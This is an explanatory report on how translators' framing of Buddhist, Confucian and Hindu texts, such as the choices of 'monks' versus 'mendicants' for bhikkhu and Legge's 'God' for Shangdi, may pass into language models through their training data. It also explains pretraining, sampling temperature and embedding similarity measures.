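# How translators' worldviews reach language models through translated classical and religious texts

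## What does it mean for a translator's worldview to reach a language model?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text a piece at a time, and they learn to do this from enormous collections of existing writing, much of it from the web. The English writing in those collections about the Buddha, Confucius or the Upanishads is largely translations and the textbooks, encyclopedia articles, sermons and blog posts that quote or rely on them. Few readers of English can check this writing against the source text, the original in Pali, Chinese or Sanskrit.

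A translator has to decide what kind of text they are translating (scripture, philosophy, practical advice) before deciding what its words mean. That decision brings assumptions into the English, whether or not the translator is aware of them, and these assumptions are the translation's framing. A model that learns from the translation may also learn its framing and pass it on to people who have never heard of the translator, though this is rather hard to prove.

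### One word in three translations

The Pali word *bhikkhu* means a fully ordained follower of the Buddha who lives on alms. Pali is the language of the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka, Thailand and Myanmar. The word appears constantly because the Buddha so often addresses bhikkhus. He preaches his first sermon to five of them, and three translators, all living Buddhist monks, refer to this group differently. Bodhi's *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* has "the bhikkhus of the group of five". Ṭhānissaro's *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion* has "the group of five monks". *Rolling Forth the Wheel of Dhamma*, which uses Sujato's wording, has "the group of five mendicants".

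"Monk" is the ordinary English word for *bhikkhu*, but it implies a man and makes many readers think of a Christian abbey. In *A Note on the Translations*, Ṭhānissaro reports that the old commentaries extend the Pali word to anyone serious about the practice, "male or female, lay or ordained". He apologises for the gender bias of his English and explains that he found no way to avoid it in a literature that originally addressed male monastics. Collett and Anālayo (2014) read the Pali differently in *Bhikkhave and Bhikkhu as Gender-inclusive Terminology in Early Buddhist Texts*. They argue that *bhikkhu* is an umbrella term for "monk or nun", and sometimes for laypeople as well. Part of their evidence is that the Buddha addresses a disciple called Anuruddha and two companions as "Anuruddhas", and clearly means to include the companions. If Collett and Anālayo are right, "monks" narrows an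 audience that the Pali leaves open, and readers can't tell this from the English.

*A few terms to consider*, a forum post on translation choices, argues for translating *bhikkhu* as "mendicant". It rejects "monk" because the word is gendered, and "monastic" because it means someone who lives in a monastery, which many of the Buddha's followers did not. "Mendicant" is close to the root sense: 84000's *དགེ་སློང་།*, a glossary entry from a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon, gives the literal meaning of the Sanskrit form, *bhikṣu*, as "beggar" or "mendicant". But the entry also describes a *bhikṣu* as someone who holds the highest grade of vows, which "mendicant" does not convey. In a discourse in Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, a brahmin who lives by begging points out to the Buddha that they are both mendicants and asks what separates them. The Buddha replies that begging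 alone does not make anyone a bhikkhu. That translation can distinguish the two because it uses "mendicant" for a related word, *bhikkhaka*, and leaves *bhikkhu* in Pali.

Leaving the word in Pali avoids suggesting an abbey or a beggar's bowl, but it gives a newcomer nothing to picture and makes the sermon look like a text for specialists.

None of the three is a mistake. In *PaliBench*, a benchmark for machine translation from Pali, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) treat such differences as interpretive choices that can be equally faithful to the original. This makes framing awkward to study, because counting errors doesn't reveal it.

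### How a phrasing becomes a model's default

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and style this way. During pretraining, no one tells it what *bhikkhu* means or which translator to rely on.

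Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "the Buddha addressed the" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "monks" 700 times, "bhikkhus" 200 times and "mendicants" 100 times. For each occurrence the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If it gives the three words probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, its average penalty is

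−(0.7 log *q*₁ + 0.2 log *q*₂ + 0.1 log *q*₃),

and this is smallest when the probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training therefore pulls the model towards the proportions in the corpus. Copies count: if a hundred websites repost the same translation and the developer does not remove the duplicates, its wording gets a hundred votes. Enough repetition can also lead to memorization, where a model can reproduce a passage nearly word for word.

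The way a model generates text can then exaggerate the majority. If the software always picks the most likely word, "monks" goes from 70% of the corpus to 100% of the output. More often the software draws words at random, and a setting called temperature can make it favour likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is in effect squared and then rescaled so that they all add up to one, which gives "monks" 91%, "bhikkhus" 7% and "mendicants" 2%.

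The model can still produce the minority wordings, however. The probability of each word depends on the preceding text, so a prompt that mentions Sujato should make "mendicants" much more likely. The model uses its default wording when nothing in the question favors another, and most people who ask a chatbot about Buddhism do not name a translator.

The second stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings, by people or other models, of which answers are better. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, and it can change the model's defaults again. Raters who know no Pali may well prefer the answer with the familiar word. A developer may reward plain modern English and so unintentionally push the model towards one translator's style. In either case, the model's wording no longer directly reflects its corpus.

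### The chain, and what would prove it

For a translator's outlook to reach someone who is typing a question to a chatbot, four things have to happen:

1. The translator frames the text.
2. The framed translation, or writing that depends on it, circulates widely.
3. That material enters the training data.
4. The model's output carries the frame.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one does nothing for the others.

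Evidence of a translator's framing comes from comparing the source text with the English and offering a defensible alternative to show that the translator had a choice. A statement of intent strengthens this evidence considerably. In *A Reader's Guide to the Pali Suttas*, Sujato (2019) describes testing each step by asking whether an ordinary person with little or no knowledge of Buddhism would understand it. The guide is also paratext, the prefaces, notes and headings around a translation, which can frame a text more openly than any single word. Sujato tells readers that the Buddha interpreted meditative states "in purely psychological terms, rejecting metaphysics entirely", a view they could take from the guide without reading any of the discourses.

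Translations circulate through licences, reprints, quotations and web copies. SuttaCentral, the website that publishes Sujato's translations, dedicates them to the public domain, so anyone may repost them. According to its notes, Sujato consulted earlier English versions, especially Bodhi's, so wording can pass from one translation to the next before any model is involved. Wording also passes into general writing. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle, drawing on a paper by Bodhi, describes how "awakening" has been displacing "enlightenment" as the English word for what happened to the Buddha under the tree. Prominent scholars and translators made that change deliberately, and ordinary practitioners picked it up from them. A model could learn "awakening" from a magazine column or a meditation app without being trained on the translations where it started.

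Searching a model's training corpus would show whether it contains the material, but the companies behind the leading models do not publish theirs, so researchers have to work from open datasets or from signs of memorization. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) cites an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a web dataset that then covered 498 languages. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them. This is direct evidence that the text is present, though it leaves open how much it weighs against everything else in the corpus. Hutchinson adds that when researchers feed religious translations to their models, they take them away from their original purpose, which was often to win converts. The wording chosen for that purpose still stays in the data.

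The last link is the hardest to establish. Hutchinson writes that models tend to reproduce the cultural values in their training data, which makes the link plausible in general but doesn't show that a given phrase came from a given book. A model that writes "monks" may not have learned the word from Ṭhānissaro, because English dictionaries and newspapers use it for Buddhist monks too. The translations also overlap. Pali Study Group's *The first discourse* matches Bodhi's text of the first sermon almost word for word, except that it has "monks" where his has "bhikkhus". An experiment would provide convincing evidence if it trained two models on corpora that differ only in which translations they contain, then compared what the models write. Without such an experiment, researchers can look for choices so peculiar to one translator that coincidence is unlikely. They can also measure whose English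 a model's own translations most resemble, as Metzger and Phophichit do, though resemblance doesn't establish the cause.

### How researchers measure closeness

Resemblance between passages needs a number, and the usual one comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage. A separate model produces it, and its makers train that model so that passages with similar content get similar lists. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, researchers usually take their cosine similarity:

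cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Real embeddings often have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let "He addressed the monks" be (3, 4), "He addressed the mendicants" be (4, 3), and "Rice prices rose in March" be (4, −3). All three have length 5. For the first two sentences, the products of matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. For the first and third, the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A similarity of 1 would mean the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

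A cosine similarity means little without something to compare it with. Across 1,700 passages from the Pali discourses, Metzger and Phophichit found average similarities of 0.891 between Ṭhānissaro and Bodhi, 0.876 between Sujato and Bodhi, and 0.859 between Sujato and Ṭhānissaro. So on this material, with this embedding model, two careful translations of the same passage typically score close to 0.9. A machine translation that scores 0.88 against Bodhi's is about as similar to it as Ṭhānissaro's and Sujato's translations are.

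Metzger and Phophichit note that "monks" and "mendicants" get nearly identical embeddings, which suits their purpose because a good translation should not lose marks for using a synonym. But the disagreement over *bhikkhu* is about the difference between those two words. Two translations can get nearly identical scores and still give readers different ideas of who was listening to the Buddha. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that two texts share a frame, and studies of framing also have to look at the words themselves.

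### Three explanations that look alike

A chatbot's answer about an Asian or African tradition may strike someone from that tradition as foreign. One possible reason is that the model learned a translator's assumptions along with the translator's English. If so, the slant should appear mainly around the translated text and its key terms, in vocabulary that matches known translations, and it should change if the translations in the training data change.

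Another possibility is a value skew, a consistent tendency for a model's answers to match the values of some societies more than others. For example, a model might reliably say that a grown daughter should take a job abroad even though her parents want her nearby. English-language forums, advice columns or raters' preferences could each produce that answer without any influence from translations of Confucius, even though it may look like a failure to understand Confucian ideas of family duty. A value skew should also appear on everyday questions that the classics don't address.

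Or the model may have had too little to learn from. Where a tradition is mainly oral, or its literature is mostly offline, a model may fall back on generalities or make things up, and its answers may change from one attempt to the next. These problems come from ignorance, but they can look like bias because the model has to draw its generalities from some source.

The three can reinforce each other. Metzger and Phophichit think Pali itself probably makes up very little of most models' pretraining data. If so, the few people who have translated the discourses into English influence models far more than any one translator of a modern French novel, since the novel's readers and critics have written plenty of other French text. Scarce data therefore makes an inherited frame more likely. The distinction still matters in practice, because adding more text might reduce a model's ignorance but leave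 the frame unchanged if all the new text repeats the same translation.

### Why "Western translator" is a loose label

Calling all this the influence of Western translators is fair for some periods and texts, but it fits the Pali discourses badly. According to a biography from MIT, Bodhi was born in Brooklyn and took full ordination in Sri Lanka in 1973 under a leading Sri Lankan scholar-monk. The Oxford Pali Translation Project's *Bhikkhu Sujato* describes Sujato as an Australian who once played in a post-punk band, belongs to a Thai forest lineage and lived in Thailand for years. Ṭhānissaro is American and translates from the Thai edition of the canon. All three belong to the religion but come from outside the societies that preserved it, and either fact might shape a translation.

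The institutions also combine Asian and European influences. Sujato recounts how Thomas Rhys Davids, an English civil servant in Sri Lanka, learned Pali from the monks there and went home to found the Pali Text Society, largely with money from Asian donors. The society was the main early publisher of the texts in Europe, and its editions introduced European habits such as titles at the head of each text, punctuation and footnotes. These editions then reached Asia, and Sujato doubts that many twentieth-century printed editions, there or elsewhere, are completely free of their influence.

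A translator's origin also doesn't predict the wording. The translator from Brooklyn left the word for monks in Pali, while the Sri Lankan monk Piyadassi's version of the first sermon, *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, has the Buddha address "five monks (bhikkhus)".

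## How does a translator's outlook get into a translation?

A translator's decisions are more useful to look at than their birthplace, which is a poor guide to wording. Translators make some of these decisions before they start translating.

### From the choice of text to the choice of word

Someone has to choose which text to translate. Chandra and Kulkarni (2022), in *Semantic and sentiment analysis of selected Bhagavad Gita translations using BERT-based language framework*, count more than 300 English translations of the Bhagavad Gita, in which the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna before a battle. The Gita is eighteen chapters of the Mahabharata, a very long Sanskrit epic that far fewer people have translated in full. Metzger (2026) notes in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* that many other classical works have no English version.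 English readers therefore tend to encounter Hinduism as a religion with one short scripture.

Translators also leave things out. In the 1930s the Hindu teacher Purohit Swami and the Irish poet W. B. Yeats translated ten of the Upanishads, the philosophical texts that close the Vedas. Purohit Swami dropped the first five of the eight chapters of the Chandogya Upanishad because ritual appears throughout them. The three he kept deal mostly with the self and the nature of reality, so the English Chandogya is more purely philosophical than the Sanskrit. *Artificial intelligence for topic modelling in Hindu philosophy* (Chandra and Ranjan, 2022) describes the cut and then includes the book in a computer analysis of the Upanishads' themes, so the analysis could not detect the ritual in the missing chapters.

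A translator can turn a book into a different kind of book by rearranging it. The Analects records sayings of Confucius and his exchanges with disciples, in an order that often seems unplanned. Giles (1910), in *The Sayings of Confucius*, translated "the greater part" of it and sorted the sayings under headings such as "Individual Virtue" and "Government and Public Affairs", which makes Confucius seem to have a theory of each. E. Bruce and A. Taeko Brooks rearranged the whole work by supposed date of composition in *The Original Analects* (1998). In *LY 1–4 in Text Order* they restore the usual sequence and remark that its opening sayings "define the context of all that follows". The first is about the pleasure of learning and rehearsing, and they think it gives the book an "academic tone".

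A translator's outlook also enters through the paratext, such as introductions and chapter titles. Eknath Easwaran's Gita has a 55-page introduction that presents the teaching as universal and timeless, and he calls the first chapter "The War Within", which Purohit Swami titles "The Despondency of Arjuna". Easwaran thus tells readers that the battle is a metaphor before they reach the first verse.

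Finally, a translator's outlook can affect how key words are translated. Purohit Swami avoided Sanskrit terms that might puzzle English readers and translated *yoga* as "spirituality", where other translators have "union". "Spirituality" suggests a private attitude and loses the sense of a discipline that someone practises. Metzger similarly says that the English chosen for Pali words like *dukkha* (often "suffering") and *nibbāna* affects what readers think the doctrine is.

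### What translation theorists have argued

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator, explains in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995) why readers rarely notice a translator's influence. English-language publishers and reviewers praise translations that read as if the author had written them in English. To achieve this, translators replace what is strange with something familiar, which Venuti calls domestication. The smoother the result, the less readers suspect that a translator made choices. Venuti objects that readers then find their own values in a foreign book and take them for the author's. He prefers foreignization, which keeps the strangeness visible. He takes the contrast from an 1813 lecture by the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, who said that a translator moves either the reader towards the author or the author towards the reader. Venuti grants that foreignizing translators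 interpret too, but he thinks their readers can at least see that they have.

Sujato's translations are a difficult case for this theory because he deliberately domesticates the text without becoming invisible as its translator. He tests whether an ordinary person would understand each step, and he publishes that test and argues for it.

André Lefevere, a Belgian scholar, was more interested in who commissions the work. In *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), he groups translations with anthologies, histories and reviews as "rewritings", through which most people know most literature. Patrons, such as a church, a court or a publisher, influence rewriters through ideology, money and status. Lefevere gives the example of the German translation of Anne Frank's diary, which softened her harsher remarks about Germans because the book had to sell in Germany. Giles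 also had patrons in this sense, since his Confucius appeared in a series called "The Wisdom of the East", whose editors wanted their books to act as ambassadors. That aim gives a translator some reason to play down whatever might put a Western reader off.

Tejaswini Niranjana's *Siting Translation* (1992) examines translation under colonial rule, mainly through William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta who translated Hindu law because he did not trust Indian experts to report it to the courts. Niranjana argues that Jones and his successors helped create the timeless, submissive Hindu they believed they were describing, and that English-educated Indians then learned about their own past from these translations. If she is right, educated Indians' agreement with a translation is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because their views may come from the translation. She also criticises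 Indian translators. Her own version of a medieval Kannada poem keeps the god's name, Guheśvara, which A. K. Ramanujan had translated as "Lord of Caves".

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah begins his essay "Thick Translation" (1993) with proverbs in Twi, a language of Ghana. One says, roughly, that a matter which troubles the Akan people is something the people of Gonja play on the brekete drum. A reader can understand every word and have no idea why anyone would say it. Appiah proposes surrounding the translation with enough notes and glosses to show what a speaker would be doing with the proverb and to whom. These notes are paratext, so they give the translator more places to frame the text as well as more ways to expose that framing.

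### Six characters from the Analects

In Analects 12.1, the disciple Yan Hui asks about *ren*, the book's central ethical term. Confucius answers 克己復禮為仁 (*ke ji fu li wei ren*). *Ke* can mean "overcome" or "be able to", and *ji* is "oneself". *Fu* is "return", *li* covers both ritual and good manners, and *wei* can mean "is" or "makes". Confucius adds that if someone did this for one day, all under heaven would *gui ren*. *Gui* can mean "go back to" or "give allegiance to".

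Chinese Notes' *The Analects of Confucius 論語* gives James Legge's Victorian translation beside the Chinese. In *Analects 12.1 and the commentarial tradition*, Kieschnick (1992) quotes the key phrase from D. C. Lau's 1979 translation. In *Reflections on Analects 12.1*, McLeod (2007) quotes Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont's 1998 translation and Edward Slingerland's 2003 translation.

| Translator | *ke ji* | *ren* | What happens in the world |
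|---|---|---|---|
| Legge | "subdue one's self" | "perfect virtue" | "all under heaven will ascribe perfect virtue to him" |
| Lau | "overcoming the self" | "benevolence" | people credit him with benevolence |
| Ames and Rosemont | "self-discipline" | "authoritative conduct" | "the whole empire would defer to this authoritative model" |
| Slingerland | "Restraining yourself" | "Goodness" | "you could lead the entire world back to Goodness" |

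Legge translates *ren* as "perfect virtue," which makes it the highest state of character. He also writes "subdue," a word used for rebels, which suggests that a man reaches this state by defeating part of himself. Kieschnick asks whether such a phrase implies that people are evil by nature, and whether ancient Chinese thinkers assumed such a stark dualism.

"Benevolence" is narrower. In English moral philosophy it means goodwill towards others, it is one virtue among several, and a person can have it without anyone noticing. This makes the saying puzzling, because it isn't obvious why going back to the rites should amount to wishing people well. A reader will probably add a reasonable explanation of their own, that people who master their selfishness have more room for kindness.

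Ames and Rosemont shift *ren* from an inner feeling to behaviour that other people can see. In their translation, a person becomes authoritative by acting well, and others follow the example. The moral theory is mainly about roles and models, and less about inner states.

Arthur Waley had earlier used Slingerland's word, "Goodness", and Kieschnick defends it as general enough to cover the Chinese word's various connotations. McLeod thinks Slingerland preserves more of the neutrality of the Chinese than Ames and Rosemont do. But a general word leaves readers to fill in their own idea of the good, and Slingerland's next lines are less neutral. He writes "The key to achieving Goodness lies within yourself", where the Chinese has only *you ji*, "from oneself". Confucius may have meant simply that nobody can do it for you, while "within yourself" suggests an inner resource to be discovered.

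The versions also translate *wei* differently. Slingerland writes that restraint and ritual together "constitute" Goodness, while McLeod's own translation has them "create" *ren*. Both are possible readings of the Chinese, but they support quite different philosophical theories. On Slingerland's reading, goodness consists in ritual conduct, while McLeod's leaves open whether something else could create it too.

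### Ames and Rosemont's case against ordinary English

Ames and Rosemont chose their odd phrase on purpose. In the introduction to *The Analects of Confucius: A Philosophical Translation*, they argue that moral words bring related concepts to mind. "Heaven", the usual English for *tian*, suggests a creator who stands outside the world, and an English reader easily reads souls and sin into the text as well. "Righteousness", for *yi*, has biblical associations.

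The Greek inheritance is harder to notice. English speakers readily think of a thing as having an essence that stays the same while its properties change, and of a person as an individual who exists before entering relationships. Ames and Rosemont hold that classical Chinese describes events and relations instead, and that for Confucius people become persons by being someone's child, friend or minister. They point out that the character for *ren* combines "person" with "two". In their view, translating it as "benevolence" reduces a whole person's conduct to a disposition inside one individual. "Authoritative" appeals to them partly because it contains "author", since such a person has made a tradition their own and adds to it.

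Hardly anyone would call a good neighbour "authoritative", though, and the word sounds uncomfortably like "authoritarian". In later essays, Rosemont and Ames call *ren* "consummatory conduct" instead.

That phrase also resembles the language of John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who wrote of "consummatory" experience. Critics suspect that Ames brought American pragmatism into Confucius when translating him into English. Tiwald (2022) argues for this suspicion in *Philosophical Systematicity and Its Implications for Confucian and Comparative Philosophy*. Before crediting an ancient thinker with a theory, Tiwald wants signs that people of the time worked on the question, such as recorded debates or technical terms. Duties to family easily pass this test, because Mengzi (Mencius), the best-known early follower of Confucius, argued about them with the Mohists, who taught impartial care for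 everyone. The question of whether reality consists of processes or substances fails, since Tiwald finds no early Confucian debate about it and many passages that treat substances as unproblematic.

Where such evidence is missing, interpreters fill the gaps with the assumptions that come most naturally to them. Tiwald writes that the result is often scholarship "reproducing Dewey, Rorty, or twentieth-century metaethics" (Richard Rorty was a later pragmatist). His example of a process reading is Ames's work on human nature in Mengzi. Tiwald doesn't object to building a modern process philosophy from Confucian materials, as long as no one presents it as what Mengzi thought.

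This weakens Ames and Rosemont's positive account more than their complaint about English. Tiwald is discussing essays on Mengzi, and his argument doesn't show that "benevolence" is a good translation of *ren*. One can accept their complaint without accepting their positive account. In *Reconsidering ren as virtue and benevolence*, Rudebusch (2013) argues that *ren* is neither a virtue nor benevolence, but he proposes "humane courtesy" and describes it as a priority in one's motives. This still locates *ren* within the individual, which Ames and Rosemont wanted to avoid.

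### How much of Legge's reading is Zhu Xi's?

Legge was a missionary, and his notes connect 12.1 with Christianity. In *The Translator as Innovative Sino-Christian Universal Thinker*, Chen (2018) describes how Legge used the passage to show the relevance of Confucian teaching to the doctrines of original sin and divine grace. These notes don't establish that the hostility to the self in "subdue one's self" also came from Christianity.

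A translator can take on a commentator's outlook by following his reading of a phrase. Ma Rong, a Chinese scholar of the second century, explained *ke ji*, a phrase in the *Analects*, as "to restrain the self", and Kieschnick traces most of the English translations to his gloss. Yang Xiong had earlier taken the phrase to mean overcoming one's selfishness. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries became the standard for China's civil service examinations, defined *ke* as overcoming or subduing and *ji* as the selfish desires of the self. For Zhu Xi, *ren* is "the virtue of the original mind-and-heart in its wholeness", and only human desire can harm it.

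Legge's English looks much less Victorian beside this. "Subdue" is Zhu Xi's sense of the verb, and "perfect virtue" is close to a translation of his "virtue … in its wholeness". But Legge kept the plain "self" in the text itself, as Ma Rong had, rather than writing "selfish desires". Chen's account suggests that Legge took the struggle between desire and "heavenly principle" from Zhu Xi and added the comparison with sin and grace himself. Legge did not always agree with Zhu Xi, and criticised him for implying that complete knowledge makes a person's thoughts sincere. An appraisal quoted in Chinese Heritage's *A London Lecture on Confucius by James Legge* praises Legge for favouring neither the Han dynasty commentators nor those of the Song, Zhu Xi's period.

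Chinese commentary also frames the Analects, and some of what readers take for a missionary's outlook is Chinese. Confucius said that he shows a student one corner of a subject and expects the student to find the rest. In the introduction reproduced in indi.ca's *Confucius Analects With Traditional Commentaries* (2024), Slingerland describes the commentaries as a two-thousand-year search for "the other three corners". No unframed Analects exists to compare a translation with, so saying that a translation has a frame is a weak criticism. A better one is that the translator has ruled out, without telling readers, a reading that the original leaves open.

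That criticism holds for Analects 12.1. A rival gloss, attributed to the Han scholar Kong Anguo, takes *ke* as "be able to", so that whoever can return to ritual of their own accord is good, without having to subdue anything. He Yan's third-century edition of the Analects printed this gloss next to Ma Rong's, so students could see that the authorities disagreed. In English, Waley followed the "able to" reading ("He who can himself submit to ritual is Good") and Legge followed the other, but neither sentence shows that there was a choice.

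Legge's long notes showed readers that there was a commentarial tradition. Several later printings left out the notes, and with them the comparison with original sin, but kept "subdue" and "perfect virtue" in the translation. A language model trained on these copies would learn much of Zhu Xi's view of human nature with no sign that it was his. Copies can also contain outright errors. *Confucius, The Analects*, a page on a University of California site, credits the book to Lao-Tse, the legendary founder of Daoism.

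### Three versions of the Gita

Translators may vary the vocabulary but leave the message mostly intact, in which case their outlooks would not matter much. The best support for this view in this report is Chandra and Kulkarni's study, which compared Purohit Swami's 1935 Gita, Easwaran's 1985 Gita, and Mahadev Desai's 1946 English version of Mohandas Gandhi's Gujarati translation. The most frequent two- and three-word phrases were almost entirely different in the three books. But when Chandra and Kulkarni compared embeddings verse by verse in eleven chapters, the average cosine similarity was between 0.66 and 0.69 for each pair of translators, and they concluded that the messages were mostly similar.

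Chandra and Kulkarni also compared the sentiment of the translations. A language model labelled each verse with one or more of ten emotions, and they scored the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two versions share divided by the number of different labels that appear in either. For verse 6.2, the model labelled Easwaran's version "annoyed" and "surprise", and Gandhi's "annoyed" and "joking". The two versions share one label out of three, so they score 0.33. The averages for the three pairs of translations ran from 0.50 to 0.56, which is moderate agreement. The labels are doubtful, because the model had learned to label emotions from 10,000 tweets about COVID-19. Chandra and Kulkarni acknowledge that "joking" does not suit the Gita and call the training data a major limitation.

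The embeddings are better evidence, but they address a narrower question than the one the objection depends on. Chandra and Kulkarni chose translators from a Hindu background to avoid bias, so the study can't show whether a missionary's or a colonial official's Gita would have scored the same. They also replaced the various names for Krishna and Arjuna with one name each before measuring, which removed some of the differences between translators.

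The method also favours domestication, because a translator who leaves a word in Sanskrit to avoid misrepresenting it appears to have changed the meaning. In verse 5.5, Gandhi's version keeps two Sanskrit terms: "He sees truly who sees both sankhya and yoga as one." Its similarity score was 0.295 with Easwaran's version and 0.338 with Purohit Swami's. Those two scored 0.517 with each other, even though Easwaran has "service" where Purohit Swami has "right action". Chandra and Kulkarni explain that a Sanskrit term lowers the score because models of this type learned mainly from English.

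Small differences in wording can also change doctrine substantially. In verse 6.2, Gandhi's version requires a yogi to have renounced "selfish purpose", while Purohit Swami's requires a spiritual person to have renounced "all desire". Someone who badly wanted Indian independence could meet Gandhi's condition but not Purohit Swami's.

Chandra and Kulkarni also discarded the translators' introductions and commentaries, which removed the biggest disagreement about the Bhagavad Gita. Gandhi read the battle as the conflict that goes on in every human heart, and drew a lesson of non-violence from it. Bal Gangadhar Tilak and other leaders of the independence movement argued that Krishna's advice to Arjuna made it a sacred duty to fight British rule. They could have held these opposing views even if they had agreed on the English translation of every verse.

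## What outlooks did the main English translations carry?

Gandhi's non-violent reading of the Gita was largely his own, but other outlooks were common to a profession or movement and so appear in many books. Widely read English versions carry the outlooks of Protestant missionaries, Oxford philologists, followers of the psychologist Carl Jung and American poets.

### The Chinese name for God

Missionaries in China had to choose a word for God before they could translate the Bible. Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit who reached China in the 1580s, believed that the ancient Chinese had known the true God as *tian* ("heaven" or "sky") and *Shangdi* ("the lord on high"). His successor, Niccolò Longobardi, disagreed. Early in the eighteenth century the Pope ruled against both names, and Chinese Catholics have since prayed to *Tianzhu*, "Lord of Heaven". Protestants restarted the argument in the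 1840s, when one party used *Shangdi* and another used *shen*, a general word for gods and spirits.

The choice affected what a missionary could preach. If Shangdi was God, missionaries could remind the Chinese that they had once worshipped him, but if he was only the chief of many gods, using his name would mean encouraging people to worship an idol.

Legge at first favored *shen* as the Chinese word for God. By 1848 he had switched to Shangdi, partly under the influence of two Chinese colleagues, Hong Rengan and He Jinshan. He then translated Shangdi as "God" in his English versions of the Confucian classics. In *Text of Confucianism Part 02*, Legge (1882) recalls doing so in all his versions since 1861. 19th Century Chinese-English Translation Networks' *Legge, James* describes these versions as "very much a form of argument", which Legge addressed to Europeans after most of his fellow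 missionaries had rejected his case for Shangdi.

The *Book of Documents*, a collection of speeches by early kings, shows the effect. In one speech, Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, explains why he must attack the last king of the Xia. In the Chinese, he says he fears Shangdi. Legge translates this as "as I fear God, I dare not but punish him", which makes Tang sound like a king in the Old Testament. An earlier missionary, Walter Medhurst, had translated Shangdi as "Supreme Ruler". With that phrase, Tang would still answer to a higher power, but readers could decide whether it was the God of Genesis.

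Legge knew this, and when he revised the book in 1879, he asked himself whether readers who saw "God" on every page would think more highly of early Chinese religion than they should. He considered using "Supreme Ruler" or leaving the Chinese words untranslated. He kept "God", explaining in his preface that he could no more translate *di* another way than he could translate the Chinese word for "man" as anything but "man".

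But the same character also appears before the names of Yao and Shun, two legendary kings. In 1865 Legge had translated it there as "emperor", and in 1879 he left it as "Tî". He had noticed that Chinese titles normally follow the name (King Wen is Wen Wang), whereas the old text has Di Yao. He also found no ruler who used the title in the two thousand years before 221 BC. He concluded that later generations had made gods of Yao and Shun, much as the Romans called a dead emperor *divus*. This is careful philology, but someone reading only the English would not suspect that the character translated as "God" in some sentences is the same one left as "Tî" before the names of two kings.

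### Legge's critics and his defence

In June 1880 twenty-three missionaries complained about the volume to its editor, Max Müller, a German-born Sanskrit scholar at Oxford. They called it "of a distinctly partisan character" and asked why Legge had not translated Shangdi as "Supreme Ruler" or left it in Chinese. Müller (1882) printed his answer in *Introduction to the Science of Religion*. He argued that readers who knew no Chinese would take an untranslated Shangdi for a proper name like Jupiter, and that "Supreme Ruler" would make them think of God anyway. To the objection that *tian* also means the sky, he replied that the Bible uses "heaven" for God too, as when the prodigal son in Luke's gospel says he has "sinned against heaven".

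Müller admitted that he was hardly an impartial judge, because he had taken the same view of Shangdi in print in 1852. His best defence, which works only for readers who have the preface, was that Legge had used it to set out the rival translations and take responsibility for his choice. Müller wrote that he would have pleaded guilty if "God" had appeared without any warning.

Other missionaries were harsher. In 1877 Legge sent a paper to a missionary conference in Shanghai, arguing that the earliest Confucian religion had some knowledge of the true God. The organisers left it out of the proceedings. One critic thought that Legge's argument, taken to its conclusion, removed any strong reason to send missionaries. A writer calling himself "Inquirer" accused Legge of "a crime as well as a blunder" for believing that Confucius meant God by "Heaven", according to a newspaper article by the missionary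 John Chalmers that Müller reprinted. Inquirer preferred to interpret the word as "the Firmament deified". Andrew Happer, one of the twenty-three, used the same pseudonym in *The State Religion of China* (1881).

"Missionary framing" is a poor name for what Legge did if it suggests that missionaries in general agreed with him. Chalmers counted all the Germans, the English and Scottish Presbyterians, the Wesleyans and the London missionaries on Legge's side. But the twenty-three had already written that very few even of those who used Shangdi in their Bibles thought the Shangdi of the classics was Jehovah. These claims could both be true, because a preacher can borrow a local word for God, as Samuel Crowther did in his Yoruba Bible, without believing that everyone who used it before meant the same God.

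Legge's scholarship is also part of his defence. 19th Century Chinese-English Translation Networks describes his heavy reliance on Chinese teachers, especially in his early years, to understand the classics and to decide which commentaries to follow. The best known of these teachers was the writer Wang Tao. Unlike many of his contemporaries, Legge named the people who helped him, as the New York Public Library's *Shi ba luo han xiang* notes. He also knew the critical scholarship of the Qing, the dynasty then in power, which gave him grounds for departing from Zhu Xi. *James Legge's Hermeneutical Methodology as Revealed in His Translation of the Daxue* concludes that his affinity with Zhu Xi was subtler than earlier accounts had suggested. Legge did draw on Zhu Xi in his thinking about God, though. Chen shows that he found a universal creator in Zhu Xi's thoughts about nature, although most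 historians of philosophy take the principle that orders Zhu Xi's universe to be impersonal.

Legge's opinions also changed as he read. *The Victorian Translation of China* (Global China Center, 2014), a review of Norman Girardot's biography of the same name, describes how he went from denying that Confucius was a great man to calling him "a very great man". On a visit to Beijing in 1873, Legge and his companions took off their shoes at the Temple of Heaven, where emperors sacrificed to Shangdi. Eber describes them standing in a circle and singing the Christian doxology. Legge plainly believed that the emperors had been worshipping God there.

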